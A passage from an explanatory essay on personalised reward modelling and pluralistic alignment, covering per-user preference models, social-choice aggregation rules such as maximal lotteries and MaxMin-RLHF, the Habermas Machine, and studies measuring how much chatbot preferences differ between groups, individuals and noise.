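where M is the weighted average of the score differences and S is their weighted variance. Suppose two basic rewards have equal weight, and one puts y ahead by 3 points while the other puts it behind by 1. The average lead is 1, which would normally mean a 73% chance. The variance is 4, so the method predicts 65%.

This makes the predicted probabilities more trustworthy. On PRISM, the typical gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 percentage points for a pooled model to 2.7, although accuracy for new users was only 1.4 points higher. The gap also narrowed in two of the three other settings that Lee and colleagues report, and widened slightly in the third. Computing the weights is also fast. It takes 0.6 milliseconds once the language model has processed a user's judgments, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for the methods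 that fit them.

However, the method's measure of uncertainty has limits. Every added judgment reduces the variance σ_u², even if it disagrees with the others. Also, S depends on how widely the weights are spread, so the method makes the same cautious predictions for someone known to like several styles as for someone whose taste is unclear.

### Tastes outside the shared features

Nearly all these methods treat people as different mixtures of a small number of shared components, which may be features, basic rewards or directions of change. This assumption lets them model a person from a few judgments. Variational preference learning is more flexible, because z can affect the score in complicated ways, but its two networks can still represent only the kinds of difference they have learned from the training users. Barreto and colleagues warn that a model with too many features may in effect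 become a separate reward model for each rater, with features that are of little use for anyone else.

Barreto and colleagues' design can handle new combinations of known features. Even if every rater liked detail, it can give a new user a negative weight on detail. LoRe can't do this unless one of its basic rewards already favours brevity.

A taste that depends on something the features don't measure is a problem for every design. Suppose the features are again detail and formality, and a new user cares only whether an answer cites its sources. When two answers are equally detailed and formal, the feature differences are (0, 0), and the model predicts that each has a 50% chance of being preferred, whatever the weights. More judgments from this user don't change that. If answers with sources also tend to be more detailed, the fitted weight on detail will be positive. Predictions will then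 be somewhat better than chance, but best-of-n sampling may give the user very detailed answers without sources.

The theory behind P-ShareLoRA puts a number on this error. Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall in user i's expected reward is at most proportional to

√(E + T + b_i).

E is the estimation error, which shrinks as judgments accumulate. T reflects how much of all the users' ideal corrections lies outside the shared directions, and b_i is the squared size of the part of user i's ideal correction that lies outside them. Collecting more judgments doesn't reduce T or b_i.

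This can leave a small minority badly served by a model that performs well on average. Suppose that 99 users need a correction of size 1 in one direction, one user needs a correction of the same size in an unrelated direction, and the model can represent only one shared direction. The best choice overall is the direction that suits the 99, because it captures 99% of the total squared correction. Then b_i is 0 for each of them and 1 for the remaining user, who gets no personalisation. Liu and colleagues' bound on the average over users has no separate term for this person. A per-user model with shared features doesn't average people's scores as a pooled model does, but it still lets the majority determine which differences it can represent.

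A developer can reduce the problem by recruiting more varied raters and allowing more features, though each added feature means another weight to fit for every new user. Barreto and colleagues note that their design makes it easy to add handcrafted features, for example for safety or factual accuracy, and a feature for cited sources would solve the problem in the example. But the developer first has to discover that something is missing. One sign is a user whose average penalty stays near 0.69, the level of pure guessing, after dozens of judgments. That user may care about something the features leave out, or may be choosing almost at random. Repeating some of the questions would help distinguish these cases, because someone with a definite but unmodelled taste will mostly make the same choices again.

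## The case for keeping the disagreement and aggregating by an explicit rule

A chatbot can give Nadia a detailed answer and Tom a brief one, but some outputs have to be the same for both. A company needs one policy on which requests its chatbot refuses, and one default answer for visitors it knows nothing about. A committee that asks a chatbot to draft its position needs a single text. Perfect models of every user would show how far people disagree about such an output, but not what it should be.

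Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should settle such cases by an openly chosen rule and draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Pooled training already acts much like a Borda count, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* observes that machine learning systems often apply such rules "without explicit normative scrutiny".

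Conitzer and colleagues describe several points at which a developer could use a voting rule. The rule could combine a jury's rankings of the answers to each training question, and the reward model could learn from the combined ranking. Alternatively, the developer could train a model to predict individual ratings and assemble a simulated electorate that resembles the people the system will affect. To answer a question, the system would generate many candidate answers, predict every simulated voter's rating of each, and apply the voting rule to those ratings to choose which answer to return.

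Building a separate system for each camp would avoid some of these votes. But Conitzer and colleagues point out that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that systems with rival aims could conflict.

### What Arrow's theorem leaves open

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 seems to rule out a fair way to combine people's rankings. It covers rules that turn any collection of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. Arrow set two conditions for such a rule. If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking must put A above B. The collective order of A and B must also depend only on how people order those two, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, which copies one person's ranking, meets both conditions.

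The usual response, which Conitzer and colleagues share, is to relax independence. Many reasonable rules then become available, but they can disagree. Their example has 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count elects C, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B 12 to 11. A rule called ranked pairs starts from the majority votes, which run in a circle: A beats B 12 to 11, B beats C 13 to 10, and C beats A 15 to 8. It discards the narrowest result, A's win over B, and elects B.

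So the choice of rule can decide the outcome, and Arrow's theorem doesn't determine which rule to use. It doesn't favour pooled training either, since the Borda count also violates independence. The theorem covers only rankings, so it doesn't exclude rules that use comparable measures of how much each person gains. It also assumes that the rule leaves nothing to chance.

### Helping the worst-off group

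Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, judge a chatbot by the group it serves worst. Their method looks for the chatbot that maximises

minimum over groups u of (average reward r_u of the chatbot's answers) − λ × (distance from the starting chatbot),

where r_u is the reward model for group u and λ limits how far training may move the chatbot. The method first finds the groups much as PREC does. Then, in each round of reinforcement learning, it works out which group currently has the lowest average reward and trains the chatbot on that group's reward model alone.

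Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, a pooled reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. Accuracy fell to 49% when the first group was twice as large and to 42%, worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large.

The evidence that MaxMin-RLHF solves the problem is weaker. For three pairs of groups, GPT-4 compared each trained chatbot with the starting one on 50 questions. The MaxMin chatbot won 54.5% to 60% of the comparisons for every group, while the chatbot trained on a pooled ten-to-one mixture won only 45% to 46% for the smaller group. However, the MaxMin reward models had learned from an even mixture of the groups. When the pooled mixture was also even, MaxMin led by 0.8 to 8 percentage points, and a win rate measured on 50 questions is typically off by about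 7 percentage points.

Finding the minimum also requires comparing rewards between groups, and the judgments don't determine the right scale for doing so. Adding ten to all of one group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but that group will then look well served, and training will optimize only for the other group. The developer has to choose a common scale, for example by measuring each group's gain over the starting chatbot.

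Some datasets don't contain enough information to apply an egalitarian rule. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would choose the first. Halpern and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey that a single comparison per rater can't show which answer an egalitarian should choose, because opposed camps and indifferent raters look the same in the data. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing groups makes MaxMin training unstable, and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

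### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery gives each answer with a certain probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities beats it on average. Let M(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. The probabilities p form a maximal lottery if

Σ p(y) q(z) M(y, z) ≥ 0 for every rival set of probabilities q.

If one answer is drawn from p and another from q, a random person will choose the one from p at least half the time.

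If 60% of people prefer answer a and 40% prefer b, the maximal lottery always gives a. A chatbot that gave b even 10% of the time would lose to one that always gives a. The lottery is random only when no answer beats all the others. With the 23 voters above, it gives A 3/11 of the time (27%), B 7/11 (64%) and C 1/11 (9%). Against a chatbot that always gives C, the lottery loses by 7 votes when it draws A and wins by 3 when it draws B, so its average margin is zero: 3/11 × (−7) + 7/11 × 3 = 0.

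Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated choices. With five voters, the model trained with standard RLHF almost always answered red, while the model trained with a method that approximates maximal lotteries almost always answered blue, the majority's favourite. Without green as an option, the RLHF model switched to blue and the lottery model's answer did not change. When three voters' preferences formed a cycle, the lottery model gave each colour about a third of the time, but the RLHF model answered green.

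Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies a version of Arrow's conditions that allows for chance. Exact duplicates of an answer do no harm, but Halpern and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey that near-duplicates can change the lottery, however closely they resemble the original.

### Matching the split

Maximal lotteries ignore a minority of 40% whenever the majority has a clear favourite. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead train a set of reward functions that reproduces the split. Each function r_j has a weight α_j, and the weights add up to 1. For any two answers, the set predicts that

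share who prefer y to y′ = total weight of the functions with r_j(y) > r_j(y′).

The set is pairwise calibrated if these predictions match the real shares. Halpern and colleagues measure error as the average squared difference between the two. On a pair where people split 60/40, a single reward function can only predict 100% or 0%, so its squared error is at least 0.4², or 0.16. Two functions that rank the pair in opposite orders, weighted 0.6 and 0.4 to match the split, have no error.

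The set of reward functions can be small. Suppose a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, one function per person, and use them to estimate the share p of the population that prefers one response to another. The mean squared error would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, the typical error would therefore be at most 10 percentage points, however large the population.

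Finding a good set is harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even for a single question when every share is known. They therefore train one function at a time to correct the errors of those before it. If 60% of people prefer y to y′ and the first function ranks y above y′, the predicted share for y is 100%, which is 40 points too high, so training pushes the next function towards y′. After adding each function, they adjust all the weights.

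On four public datasets, sets of two to four functions had a lower error than any single function could, and the gains tapered off at about six functions. This comparison favours the sets, because it treats a single reward model as a yes-or-no vote. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 60% preference for y, by scoring y 0.41 higher than y′. But best-of-n sampling with that model would still always choose y over y′, whereas a calibrated set includes a function that favours y′.

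The method needs several judgments of each pair, so Arena's single votes aren't enough. Matching the population's split on every pair also doesn't guarantee a match on longer lists. If half the population ranks three answers a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a, every pair splits 50/50 and nobody puts b first. If all six possible rankings are equally common, every pair still splits 50/50, but a third of people put b first. A set calibrated on pairs can't distinguish these two populations.

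Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove functions with extreme preferences while losing only a limited amount of accuracy. This offers little protection where people are deeply divided, because a function counts as extreme only if it disagrees with a random rater more than twice as often as the best function does. In the most divided of the four datasets, the majority averages 63%, so even the best function would disagree with a random rater 37% of the time, and an extreme one would have to disagree more than 74% of the time.

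Group distributional preference optimization (GDPO) aims for the same proportions with a single chatbot. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, designed it to correct a fault in direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a chatbot on judgments without a separate reward model. When some raters prefer y and others y′, their judgments push DPO in opposite directions and the larger group wins. GDPO has the chatbot choose a stance before it writes an answer:

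P(answer) = Σ P(stance) × P(answer, given the stance).

One part of the training matches the probability of each stance to the actual share of the group that holds it. The other trains the chatbot to favor answers that fit the chosen stance, so judgments from people with opposing views no longer cancel out.

Yao and colleagues tested GDPO on conversations that GPT-3.5 wrote from GlobalOpinionQA questions. With Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, GDPO's average Jensen-Shannon distance from the real US shares was 0.068, compared with 0.352 for DPO and 0.122 for ordinary training on example answers. GDPO also came closest on Amazon film reviews, where the stance was a star rating. But according to GPT-4o, only 58% of the answers in the US test expressed the stance the chatbot had chosen, so the written opinions may have been further from the real shares than the stances were. GDPO also requires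 a list of stances for each question and a separate model for each group.

### Four results from a 60/40 split

To compare the rules, suppose that 60% of users value answer a at 1 and b at 0, and the other 40% the reverse. The table ignores any limit on how far training may change the chatbot, and assumes that the developer draws a function at random from the calibrated set for each question.

| Rule | How often the chatbot gives a | Users who get their preferred answer | Minority users who do |
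|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Pairwise calibration | 60% | 52% | 40% |
| GDPO | 60% | 52% | 40% |

With a 99/1 split, MaxMin-RLHF would still give each answer half the time, because the size of a group doesn't enter its objective.

MaxMin-RLHF looks better if everyone values a compromise, c, at 0.7. It then always gives c, which raises the worst-off group from 0.5 to 0.7 and the average user to 0.7 as well. The maximal lottery still gives a, which 60% of users prefer to c. A calibrated set that mirrors these users never gives c either, because each function ranks a or b first. GDPO would offer c only if it were some users' stated stance. So for a shared text, much depends on whether the system can write a good compromise and recognise it.

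### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built a system for this purpose, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted many candidate group statements from these opinions. A personalised reward model then predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings, giving everyone equal weight.

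The voting rule had to be independent of clones, which means that near-identical drafts must not split the vote. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group choosing a restaurant. If 52% want the Chinese restaurant and 48% want the Indian one, the Chinese restaurant wins. But if someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately and its supporters divide equally between them, the Indian restaurant wins with 48% against 26% for each floor.

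Participants then ranked a selection of the drafts themselves, and the same rule determined the winner. They wrote criticisms of it, the system produced revised statements, and they voted again. The predictions therefore only shortlisted drafts, and real votes could correct them. The simulated electorate that Conitzer and colleagues propose for live chatbots has no such check.

In a test with 75 groups, participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statement to one written by a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and a bonus for winning, not professionals. The test covered the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the voting rule contributed. In three further sets of groups, 64% to 68% of participants preferred the revised statement to the first one.

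To see whose views the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to place every opinion and statement on a line between agreement and disagreement. Minorities averaged 29% of a group, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those written after the criticisms. A simple majority vote between two opposing statements would have given the minority no weight.

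The discussions also changed people's minds. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of people for and against a proposal. This gap grew by about 8 percentage points on average, but it didn't grow in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. All the rules in the table treat preferences as fixed, but when the goal is a shared statement, some of the disagreement may disappear if people can respond to a draft. However, more people moved towards the majority than away from it, and the system doesn't check facts, so a group can converge on a mistake. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate, and Tessler and colleagues accept that private exchanges with a machine give people less chance to build those relationships.

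### Random answers, strategic raters and disputed groups

When a rule draws answers at random, two people can ask the same question and get different answers. Conitzer and colleagues reply that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may also be unfair, since any one answer leaves out relevant considerations. Chatbots' answers already vary somewhat at random. A developer can also avoid the draw by using a voting rule to pick several representative answers and showing them all. Halpern and colleagues recommend random draws mainly for creative work, and consider a neutral answer or a refusal safer on highly contested issues.

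Randomness is a much worse idea for safety rules. If 60% of people want a chatbot to refuse a dangerous request and it refuses 60% of the time, someone who asks three times has a 78% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.6³). A safety rule has to give the same result every time, so a developer who wants to protect minority views on safety needs a compromise policy or a higher threshold for allowing a request.

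Aggregation also gives raters a reason to lie. Someone whose judgments affect only their own chatbot gains nothing by misreporting their taste. Suppose instead that three people rate an answer for everyone, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6, with an average of 5. The first rater can lower the average to 4, closer to their own view, by reporting 0. Conitzer and colleagues point out that taking the median would defeat this tactic, because the median stays at 6. Every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonesty, though. Raters who don't know how others will vote find it harder to manipulate the result, but a developer can't count on that. Online, one person may also vote through several accounts.

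The most difficult objection is that somebody must decide which groups count. Under MaxMin-RLHF, a cluster of users who enjoy abusive answers has the same claim on the chatbot as everyone else combined, if the algorithm identifies them as a group. The developer could set a minimum group size or exclude some preferences, but either is a political decision. Pairwise calibration avoids dividing the population into groups, but its shares still depend on who the raters are. Yao and colleagues let the developer set GDPO's target shares by hand for fairness, which makes the decision visible but no easier.

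Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing a representative sample of raters from everyone the system will affect, as organisers do for a citizens' assembly. Alternatively, the people affected could elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether all raters should count equally, since some have more experience and others may only be following someone else's opinion.

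## How much people differ, and how much of it their group explains

If Nadia and Tom disagree because they belong to different groups, a group-level model can serve them both. If each disagrees just as often with members of their own group, a developer has to model them individually. And if Nadia would choose differently next week, even a perfect model of her tastes can't reliably predict her choice. The best way to build a reward model therefore depends on how much of the disagreement comes from each source.

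### Splitting the disagreement

Suppose that two groups of equal size choose between answers y and y′, and that each group contains two kinds of people in equal numbers:

| Users | Chance of choosing y |
|---|---|
| Half of group A | 90% |
| The other half of group A | 30% |
| Half of group B | 70% |
| The other half of group B | 10% |

Group A chooses y 60% of the time, group B 40%, and the whole population 50%. If we record a choice of y as 1 and a choice of y′ as 0, the variance of the choices divides exactly into three parts:

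p̄(1 − p̄) = average of (p_g − p̄)² + average of (p_u − p_g)² + average of p_u(1 − p_u).

Here p_u is a user's chance of choosing y, p_g is the average for the user's group, and p̄ is the average for everyone. The first part is between-group variation, the second is within-group variation, and the third is noise in each person's choices. In the example they are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.15, which add up to 0.25. Group membership accounts for 4% of the variance, lasting differences between members of the same group for 36%, and noise for 60%.

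In this example, a model can predict 60% of the choices from a user's group alone and 80%, the most any model can achieve, from information about the individual user.

### How often people agree with themselves

The noise in real judgments is hard to measure because developers rarely ask anyone the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons.

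If someone picks their favourite with probability p each time they see the same pair of answers, two of their choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A p of 0.8 gives a 68% chance of a match, so even a perfect model of these people could predict at most about 80% of their choices. The limit could be as low as 68% if they were certain about some pairs and chose at random on the rest. This calculation ignores the option of calling the answers about the same. Ten people are too few for a reliable figure, and the margin of error is at least 11 percentage points.

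A larger experiment shows that people can be inconsistent within a single sitting. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back two years after the original study. Each participant talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which, rated every conversation from 0 to 100, and ranked the chatbots. The highest-rated chatbot also ranked first 68.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The participants therefore had real preferences, but nearly a third of the time their favourite depended on whether the researchers asked for ratings or a ranking.

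*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research to explain such results. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions were almost unrelated to their own answers from months earlier. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Others form a preference on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind.

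Consistent raters can also interpret the same word differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, a per-user model will treat this as a difference in taste, although clearer instructions might remove it. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any large set of raters would flip some close votes, so inconsistency probably doesn't account for all of these changes.

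### The spread of tastes on Arena

The most detailed estimate of how much tastes vary comes from the 128,317 Arena comparisons that Fradkin and colleagues analysed in November 2026. In slightly simplified form, their model gives a response the following value for user u:

V = Σ (b_k + d_k(u)) x_k − a(u) L(s) + δ.

The x_k are measurable features of the response, such as its length and whether it contains emoji, and a few attributes of the language model that wrote it. The average user's taste for feature k is b_k, and d_k(u) is how far user u departs from it. L(s) is the loss from an accuracy score s below the maximum of 10, a(u) is how much the user cares about accuracy, and δ is the remaining appeal of the language model. Users choose between two responses as in the Bradley-Terry model, except that they can also reject both. Tastes can also shift with the prompt. For example, accuracy matters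 less on prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win.

Each Arena prompt has only one vote, so Fradkin and colleagues assumed that the departures d_k follow a bell curve and estimated its width, rather than estimating any particular person's tastes. Single votes can reveal this width because differences in taste affect the vote totals. Suppose that voters reject both responses 15% of the time when neither contains emoji. If emoji raise a response's value by 1 for half the voters and lower it by 1 for the rest, their average effect on value is zero. But when both responses contain emoji, the rejection rate rises to 19%, because the voters who dislike emoji reject many more pairs and the others only slightly fewer.

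The estimates show that people often disagree about the direction of a preference, not just its strength:

| Feature | Average taste | Standard deviation across users | Users with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% |
| Table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% |
| Link | −0.06 | 1.5 | 48% |
| Greater length | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% |

These tastes are on the same scale as Bradley-Terry scores. A user whose taste for links is one standard deviation above average would choose a response with a link over an otherwise identical one 81% of the time. A user one standard deviation below average would do so 17% of the time.

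Some of these differences matter little in practice. About three in ten users have such a weak preference about emoji that they would pick the version with emoji between 40% and 60% of the time. The features that divide people most are also rare. Only 11% of the responses contained emoji, 6% contained a table and 4% contained a link.

People agree more about accuracy, which had the largest effect on votes. When one response scores 7 for accuracy and another scores 3, a user with average tastes picks the more accurate one 73% of the time. The model estimates that 16% of users don't care about accuracy at all, but only if it assumes that nobody prefers wrong answers. Without that assumption, it fits the votes equally well and estimates that 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate responses. Some of the variation may also come from the language model that scored accuracy. A second, stronger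 model agreed with it 81% of the time on whether a response's accuracy was low, middling or high.

### What it is worth to know the user

Fradkin and colleagues then calculated how much a platform could gain by matching responses to users. They collected answers from ten language models to 4,916 prompts and drew 1,000 simulated users from the estimated distribution of tastes. They compared matching with always showing the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten models for the average user.

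| What the platform knows | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| The prompt and all ten answers | 54% |
| The user's tastes only | 55% |
| The user's tastes, the prompt and all ten answers | 65% |

Adding the user's tastes to the prompt and answers brings 69% of the total gain in average value. With only the user's tastes, the platform has to assign each user the same language model for every prompt, without seeing its answers, and this achieves 30% of the total gain. The two kinds of information work best together, so the 69% does not mean that the user matters more than twice as much as the prompt.

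Only part of the gain comes from differences between the ten language models. If a platform that knows the user's tastes picks the best of ten answers from Gemini alone (best-of-n sampling), its pick wins 61% of the time. Using ten different models raises the figure to 65%, even though the models the platform selects have lower benchmark scores than Gemini on average.

A real platform has to learn a user's tastes from past choices. In the simulation, 40 comparisons raised the win rate to 60% and closed 58% of the gap in average value between using the prompt and answers alone and using them with perfect knowledge of the user's tastes.

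Fradkin and colleagues also tried steering, which means describing the user's tastes in the prompt. They turned each simulated user's strongest tastes into at most four instructions, such as to keep the answer short or avoid emoji. Gemini's steered answers beat its ordinary ones 68% of the time when judged by the intended user's tastes, but only 49% when judged by the average user's. Steering therefore suited the answers to the individual user rather than improving them in general. Choosing among steered and ordinary answers from six language models raised the win rate to 77%.

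Links account for 42% of the gain from steering Gemini, and a link counts as valuable in the model whether or not it works. If links were worth nothing, steering would win 61% of the time. No human voted on these results. Fradkin and colleagues used the same estimates to create the users and to score the answers, so any error in the estimated tastes also affects the win rates.

The biggest uncertainty is whether people's tastes last. In the emoji example, the rejection rate would also rise to 19% if every voter liked emoji on half of their visits and disliked them on the other half. The estimated spread doesn't show how much of the variation comes from lasting differences between people, but the win rates are calculated as if all of it does.

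For a feature that leaves the average user indifferent, the gain from knowing a user's taste is proportional to the standard deviation of the part of users' tastes that lasts. If only half the variance lasts, the gain is about 29% smaller (1 − √0.5) than if all of it did. If none of it lasts, a user's past choices don't help predict later ones. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest following the same users for longer.

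*PRISM-X* provides some evidence over a longer period. In 2025, participants were shown the descriptions of their preferences that they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that the descriptions still applied. But people readily agree with their own words, and what they say they want doesn't always predict what they choose.

In a stricter test within the same experiment, Kirk and colleagues trained two chatbots on the 2023 ratings, one with a separate embedding for each participant and the other with the ratings pooled. Two years later, participants rated their personal version only 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale. Lasting differences between these people may be small, or the old ratings may have been too few to reveal them.

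### Personal rankings from a few dozen votes

A public collection of Arena votes from 2023 links votes to voters. In *Personalized Benchmarking* (April 2026), Gârbacea, Wang and Tan used it to rank 20 language models separately for each of the 115 people who had voted at least 25 times, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each person's votes. The average correlation between these individual rankings and the ranking for all voters was 0.04, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They conclude that a global ranking is "actively misleading" for most users.

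However, these personal rankings rest on very few votes. The average user asked 59 questions and saw two models each time, so each of the 20 models appeared only about six times. Suppose that everyone had identical tastes and that the models' true win rates ranged evenly from 25% to 75%. Those win rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. A win rate estimated from six votes is typically off by 0.19, so one user's estimates would correlate with the true win rates at only about

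0.15 / √(0.15² + 0.19²) ≈ 0.6.

For a user with the minimum of 25 votes, the expected correlation is 0.45. If the true win rates ranged only from 40% to 60%, the expected correlation would be 0.29 even with six appearances per model. Small samples alone can therefore make people with the same tastes appear to disagree about which models are best.

Gârbacea and colleagues also ranked the models by Elo, a system from chess that adjusts two competitors' scores after every contest. On the same votes, the average correlation with the global ranking was 0.43. Small samples alone could produce this correlation, so it isn't evidence that tastes differ.

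The correlation of 0.04 is lower than sampling error would explain, but it is hard to attribute to taste because another method gives 0.43 from the same votes. The fitting procedure is a more likely cause. With so few votes, the Bradley-Terry model gives an infinitely high score to any language model that never lost, even if it appeared only once, and an infinitely low score to any that never won. Gârbacea and colleagues instead suggest that the Bradley-Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences, which Elo smooths away.

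Splitting each person's votes in half would help settle whether personal taste matters. If it does, the rankings from the two halves should resemble each other more than they resemble rankings from equally small samples of other people's votes.

Gârbacea and colleagues could partly predict a person's ranking from the topics and style of their questions. Their predictions had 35% less error than an average ranking under Elo, and 12% less under the Bradley-Terry model. But they chose the design of their networks by its performance on the same 18 users they tested it on, so the figures are probably too favourable. If the effect is real, some of the apparent differences in taste arise because people ask for different things, as Moondra and colleagues' finding about languages also suggests.

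### What group membership explains

Average ratings differ between demographic groups. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presented ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Participants judged responses that a language model without safety filters had written to prompts about gender, using five scales that included toxicity and emotional awareness.

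Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages are presumably changes in odds, because that is what the regression estimates. If half the women rated a response above a given point on the toxicity scale, about 45% of the men would. If half the White participants rated it above a given point on the emotional awareness scale, about 59% of the Black participants would.

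Differences of this size explain little of the variation. In such a regression, the random variation in ratings has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. Odds that are 44% higher correspond to a gap of 0.36 on the same scale. Between two groups of equal size, this gap contributes a variance of (0.36 / 2)², or about 0.03, 1% of the total. The true share is even smaller, because this total leaves out lasting differences between individuals and between responses.

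Ali and colleagues also measured how much members of the same group agreed about toxicity, using a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, 0.33 among conservatives and 0.44 among Black participants. People who share a sex, a political outlook or an ethnicity evidently still disagree a great deal. But no participant rated the same response twice, so we can't tell how much of this disagreement is lasting and how much is noise.

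*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) found that demographics and similar traits explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variance across ten datasets of subjective judgments about texts, while differences between the texts explained up to 70%. In the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters, such traits explained more than 70% of the variance, probably because many of a political survey's questions can nearly be answered from a voter's party and ideology. Success at predicting opinion polls, such as GPO's, is therefore weak evidence that a group-level model would predict well which chatbot answers people prefer.

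Demographics add even less when a developer already has a person's own judgments. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) compared models given the identity of the person who made each judgment with models also given that person's demographics, and found no clear benefit from adding the demographics. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of treating a group's average as a fact about each member. In the example at the start of this section, group A prefers y, but half its members usually choose y′, so a chatbot that gives everyone in group A answer y will disappoint that half most of the time.

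Opinion surveys show a similar pattern. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) trained a model on 68,846 Americans' answers to 3,699 General Social Survey questions asked between 1972 and 2021. The model learns an embedding for each respondent from that person's answers to other questions. Adding demographics made no significant difference to its predictions, although they kept party and ideology in the final version.

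The personal embeddings mattered much more. Given one person who had agreed with a statement and one who hadn't, the model rated the first as more likely to agree 86% of the time. When Kim and Lee shuffled the embeddings between respondents, this fell to 72%.

Their model reproduced differences between groups well, especially by education and political stance, but it understated the variation within most groups. A developer who relied on such predictions instead of real answers would underestimate how much a per-user model could add.

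### Telling a language model the user's demographics

The simplest way to use group membership is to state it in the prompt. The results have been poor, though most of the tests used models from 2024 or earlier. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested how well nine language models could predict how offensive or polite Americans found various texts. Without a demographic label, the predictions were generally closer to the ratings of White participants than to those of Black or Asian participants. Naming a group in the prompt improved some predictions and made others worse. For example, it helped GPT-3.5 predict which texts Asian participants found offensive, but increased GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's errors on Black participants' politeness ratings.

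A label can also fail to reproduce the differences between groups. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups that disagree strongly in reality also do so when a language model simulates them. The correlations between real and simulated disagreement were weak or negative, whereas faithful simulations would produce a strong positive correlation. GPT-4o's correlation was −0.37 for judgments of how appealing websites were.

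More detailed descriptions of people didn't help. In marketing tasks, language models were 61.8% accurate when given only a person's age and gender, but 50.7% accurate when given customer profiles written by experts. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that adding traits made the language model's internal representations of different people more alike, though some combinations of traits kept them more distinct than others.

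The method did no better with real users. In *PRISM-X*, participants gave conversations with a chatbot prompted with their demographics an average rating of 52 out of 100. Adding a summary of their earlier preferences raised the average to 59, and the chatbot with personal embeddings averaged 65. Much of the gap came from the prompted chatbots' shorter answers. Kirk and colleagues used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and expect prompting to work better with stronger models.

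How a language model learns about a person's background may also matter. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares cues such as names, explicit labels and earlier conversations, and the results vary with the cue, as its title indicates.

Bang and colleagues found that the strongest newer model predicts a group's survey answers better than simply using the whole population's result as the prediction. But even a perfect prediction of a group's average doesn't show which members disagree with it.

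### The judgments that would settle it

None of the main datasets can divide disagreement about chatbot answers into its three parts. Arena collects one vote per prompt. PRISM's participants wrote their own questions, so two people rarely judged the same pair of answers, and differences between people are mixed up with differences between questions. Ali and colleagues had about three people rate each response, but each person rated it only once.

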